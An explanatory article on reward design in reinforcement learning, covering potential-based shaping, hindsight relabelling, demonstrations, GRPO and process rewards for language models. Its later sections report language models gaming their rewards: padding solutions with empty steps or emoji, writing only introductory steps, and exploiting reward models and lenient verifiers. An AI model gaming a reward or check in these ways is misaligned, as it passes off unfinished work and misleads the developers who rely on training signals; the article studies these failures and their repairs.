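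Potentials made learning only marginally faster, but they made the results more consistent. The final variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone. Potentials were also much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the results changed far less with the potential-based versions. A heavily weighted direct reward made the robot run less well in order to earn more of the extra reward. The reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

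The robot's height shows the same difference on a small scale. With direct rewards, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' guess. With potentials, the guess guided the robot without binding it, and the robot settled at 0.639 metres and earned a slightly higher baseline return.

In the experiment, potential-based shaping also changed the policy that the robots learned, although in theory it leaves the best policy unchanged. Robots trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, and either form of shaping corrected this. If all the runs had reached the same optimum, the potentials could not have changed the gait. They probably steered training towards a different policy that the network could reach.

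Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potentials made training unstable, so they set gamma to 1 in the shaping term while the learning algorithm continued to use 0.99. This breaks strict policy invariance, but only slightly, because it is equivalent to using the correct shaping term and adding a reward of 1% of the potential at each step. Since the baseline reward was already dense, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether potentials can help an agent that never succeeds.

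A more recent experiment did start from sparse rewards. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to compare pairs of images and choose the one closer to the goal. They trained a scoring network on these choices and used its scores as the potential. The original reward was 1 per step once the object was in place, so they kept the potential below 0.9 and set it to zero at the end of each episode.

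They tested seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs for each method. For comparison, they also added a similarly learned score directly to the sparse reward. Always choosing the same image would have given the model an accuracy of 49.5%.

| Task | Accuracy of the model's choices | Score as potential, compared with sparse reward | Score as direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Similar gain |
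| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Window | 54.7% | Faster | Similar gain |
| Door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse than sparse |
| Drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse than sparse |

On the button task, potentials beat even a hand-designed dense reward with access to exact positions. The direct reward failed on the top burner task with 70% accuracy but worked on the window task with 55%, so accuracy alone does not predict when a direct reward is safe. With the sparse reward alone, some runs found the goal by chance and then learned quickly, but many never found it.

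Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with labels of known accuracy and trained 20 agents on the door task at each level of accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, the agents still learned to maximise the sparse reward, which is consistent with the theorem. They started more slowly than agents with no shaping but did better overall. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may make exploration more efficient, even when it points away from the goal. If so, part of the improvement in the other tasks may have had little to do with the model's judgement.

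Other researchers let a language model write the reward function, usually without the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for nine grid-world puzzles and four simulated robot tasks, and they state that their rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In one puzzle, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Without shaping, it succeeded 2.3% of the time. A reward function from a single request to Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the average over ten runs to 58.3%, but results varied widely between runs. After up to three rounds of revision, based on short training runs and warnings about common mistakes, the average reached 97.6%.

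One of the unrevised reward functions for this puzzle gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had, and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. If the reward for movement had been a difference of potentials, with gamma at 1, it would have summed to zero over each completed circle.

In another puzzle, where the agent had to get past lava, the generated rewards lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and the revised ones reached only 54.4%. Wang and colleagues did not train agents on potential-based versions, so it is unclear whether these rewards gave the wrong behaviour a higher return or only guided exploration badly. A poorly chosen potential could also have guided exploration badly.

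## Sparse rewards with a better starting point

Training with a sparse reward stalls when the starting policy almost never succeeds. Shaping keeps the same starting policy and adds intermediate rewards. A designer can instead keep the reward for success and make successes more common in the agent's experience. In 2017, robotics researchers did this by relabelling failures as successes at other goals and by using demonstrations. Language model developers have a further advantage because a pretrained model can solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins.

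### Turning failures into successes

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 on every step when the object was away from its target and 0 when it was there, which is an ordinary sparse reward lowered by 1.

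The method needs a policy and a critic that take the goal as an extra input. Suppose the target is at A and the arm pushes the box to B instead. Every step earns −1, so the episode doesn't help the critic distinguish good actions from bad ones. The algorithm stores this episode along with a copy in which B is the goal. In the copy, the final step earns 0 because the box is at the goal. This relabelling is valid because the goal influenced the arm's actions but not how the box responded to them. The learning algorithm must be one that can learn from actions its current policy would not choose, such as DDPG. Since the same network handles every goal, learning to reach B also helps it reach A.

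In one toy problem, the agent sees a row of n bits, flips one per step, and has to match a random target pattern. DQN alone solved the problem only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved 50 bits, where a random search would be hopeless because there are about 10^15 possible patterns.

DDPG solved all three robot tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. To make the lifting task easier, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of its training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in the observed positions.

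Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with several shaped ones based on the distance between the object and its target. None of these solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest two reasons. Distance is a poor substitute for the test of success, which is whether the object ends up within a certain radius of the target. A distance reward also penalises an agent for moving the object the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch it at all.

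This result goes against Irpan's premise that shaped rewards are often easier to learn from, but only for simple shaping. Popov's team needed a more elaborate reward for the Lego task, and it worked. Some of the distance rewards were differences of potentials, equal to the reduction in distance. But they replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, so the invariance theorem did not apply.

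### Learning from demonstrations

Relabelling can't teach the agent to lift a box if the arm never grasps it, because every relabelled goal is then somewhere on the table. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, solved this problem with 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. The task was to stack up to six blocks with a simulated arm.

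They kept hindsight replay and added the demonstrations to the training data, along with a term that pulls the policy towards the demonstrator's action only where the critic rates that action above the policy's own. The policy can therefore outperform the demonstrator. In another version, some episodes started from states in the demonstrations, much like the starting points in the Lego experiment.

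| Blocks and reward | Imitation only | Hindsight replay only | Both, with the added term | Same, plus demonstration starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, success only | 65% | 0% | 99% | 97% |
| 3, success only | 1% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| 4, success only | not reported | not reported | 1% | 54% |
| 4, reward per block | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5, reward per block | not reported | not reported | 49% | 50% |
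| 6, reward per block | not reported | not reported | 4% | 32% |

With three blocks, neither imitation nor reinforcement learning achieved much alone, but combining them nearly always succeeded. The results for taller towers are less reliable because Nair and colleagues were limited to two training runs per method for four and five blocks, and one for six.

With four blocks, rewarding each block in place worked much better than rewarding only the finished tower. But without the term that pulled the policy towards the demonstrations, agents stacked one more block and then stopped, because continuing might knock over a block they were already being rewarded for. Nair and colleagues describe this as another local optimum in a shaped reward.

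They also tried the more obvious approach of training a policy by imitation and then improving it with reinforcement learning. This did no better than imitation alone. The policy started out reasonable, but its critic was untrained, and the critic's inaccurate value estimates ruined the policy almost immediately. A good starting policy is therefore not always enough, because the algorithm also has to preserve it.

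A follow-up, *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019), reports solving a similar set of block-stacking tasks with a sparse reward and no demonstrations.

### Outcome rewards for language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

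This would be a very hard learning problem for an untrained policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random policy would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. Pretraining on human text makes a correct answer far more likely.

The best-known example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, before reinforcement learning and 77.9% afterward. The reinforcement learning used no worked solutions. DeepSeek also skipped the usual fine-tuning on human examples beforehand because it suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored.

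The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether a mathematical answer matched the known solution or a program passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. Neither measured the quality of the reasoning, yet during training the responses grew longer and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

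DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here, both for final answers and for individual steps, because it had observed that models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. A fixed rule for comparing two numbers leaves much less to exploit. Retraining a reward model to keep up with new exploits would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

R1-Zero started from a base model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this training with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen. This resembles Irpan's suggestion to fine-tune an already reasonable policy. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's solutions to reasoning problems,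 and found that this worked better for them than reinforcement learning alone.

### When every answer fails

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has no critic, so an untrained critic cannot ruin the starting policy as it did in Nair's experiment. Instead, the model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares them:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

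Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
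| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

If only one of the 16 answers succeeds, it gets a large positive advantage. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model then learns nothing about how to solve the problem from the rewards for its 16 long answers. Differences in the format reward could still produce non-zero advantages, but these would only teach the model to use the markers.

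How often all 16 answers fail depends on p, the chance that one answer is correct. It happens about 7% of the time at p = 15.6%, 85% at 1%, and 98% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the model would need nearly 700 answers to have an even chance of at least one success. Pretraining therefore removes the stall only for problems the model has a reasonable chance of solving. Even the finished R1 solved just 90% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the other 10% had been training problems, they would usually have contributed nothing.

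### Rewards for reasoning steps

One possible remedy is to reward good steps as well as correct answers. Of 16 wrong solutions, one may set up the right equation and make a mistake in the last line, while another may misread the question at the start. An outcome reward gives both zero. A process reward can score them differently, so the advantages are no longer all zero. It can also show which part of a long solution went wrong, whereas GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

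The scores usually come from a process reward model, a second network that reads a partial solution and rates its latest step. People can provide its training labels by marking each step right or wrong. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used automatic labels instead. From each step, another model tried to complete the solution eight times, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Such a score estimates whether success is still possible after the latest step, which is roughly what a designer wants from a potential.

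The simplest way to use these scores is to add them up, but when Gao and colleagues tried this, it made a small model worse at mathematics. A reward for correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark from 24.90% to 30.58%. When they added the step scores to this reward, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data.

The model had learned to pad its solutions. In one example, it started with sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then wrote steps such as "Step nothing" (0.13) and a lone emoji (0.20). The total return was 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps earn more than a correct answer. This padding was the better policy under the reward as written, unlike flipping the Lego brick, which probably earned less than finishing the stack.

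Gao and colleagues fixed this with a rule they call Delta. Each step earns its own score minus the score of the next step:

reward for step k = score(k) − score(k+1)

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. When the rewards from step k onwards are added together, all the later scores cancel, leaving

return from step k = score(k) + reward for a correct answer

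The cancellation works as it does in potential-based shaping, so the agent cannot increase its return by passing through more high-scoring states. Using the score as a potential would leave the policy gradient unchanged on average, but Delta changes it because the chosen step's own score stays in the return.

This method does not preserve policy invariance. A correct answer is worth 5, so a step that scores 0.2 higher is worth choosing even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by almost 4 percentage points. A mistake in the scoring model can therefore still change the best policy, but the model being trained can no longer multiply the gain by repeating the step.

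In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) scored a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that lowest score, and later steps get zero. When they used the sum, their models learned to write only introductory "thinking" steps, which scored well, and not attempt the solution, where they might make mistakes.

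The different rules are easy to compare on a made-up case. Suppose a solution has five steps that each score 0.9, and a padded version adds 100 empty steps that each score 0.13. Leaving out the reward for a correct answer, the totals are:

| Rule | Five good steps | With 100 empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Score as potential, zero at start and end | 0 | 0 |

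Only the sum rewards padding. The minimum penalizes it here, but would not penalize a model for repeating a step that scored 0.9.

Both repairs worked, mostly by removing the damage that the step scores had caused. Delta brought Gao's small model to 30.68%, about the same as training with only the reward for correct answers. Adding a cap on high scores raised this to 31.44%. Across the six models tested, the combination usually helped a little, but it slightly lowered one model's MATH accuracy when that model always chose its most likely next token.

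The results of Cheng and colleagues are more favourable to process rewards. When training used the minimum step score, process rewards alone matched the performance of outcome rewards with 30% as many training steps. When it used the sum of the scores, training collapsed at the start. Their best model, which also received checked final answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks. They did not report separately on problems where every answer had failed, so the faster training is only indirect evidence that process rewards solve the stall.

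The minimum did not end reward hacking either. Cheng and colleagues also saw models produce solutions with one step or none. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports the same two extremes in other studies, where models either add many correct but unnecessary steps or use very few, without getting more answers right.

Process rewards failed to help in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), which describes attempts with scores from a language model, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal on either dataset at any of three model sizes. A plausible reward for linear algebra also looked very different from one for logical inference, so the designer would have had to create a new reward for each kind of task, which is much the same work that Irpan complained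 about in 2018.

### When the final check is wrong

Outcome rewards avoid these problems only if the check on the outcome is sound. Multiple-choice questions are a minor weakness. R1's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight answer options, so a blind guess earns full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. When the guess is right, training strengthens whatever reasoning came before it. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

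DeepSeek also documented a clear case of reward hacking. For general requests, where no rule can check the answer, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which was more helpful. This model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning, so it gave an outcome reward. In one training run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes such failures to biases and errors in the reward model. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

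Even a check against a known answer can fail. Cheng and colleagues found that their verifier sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct. These false positives made training collapse within five updates.
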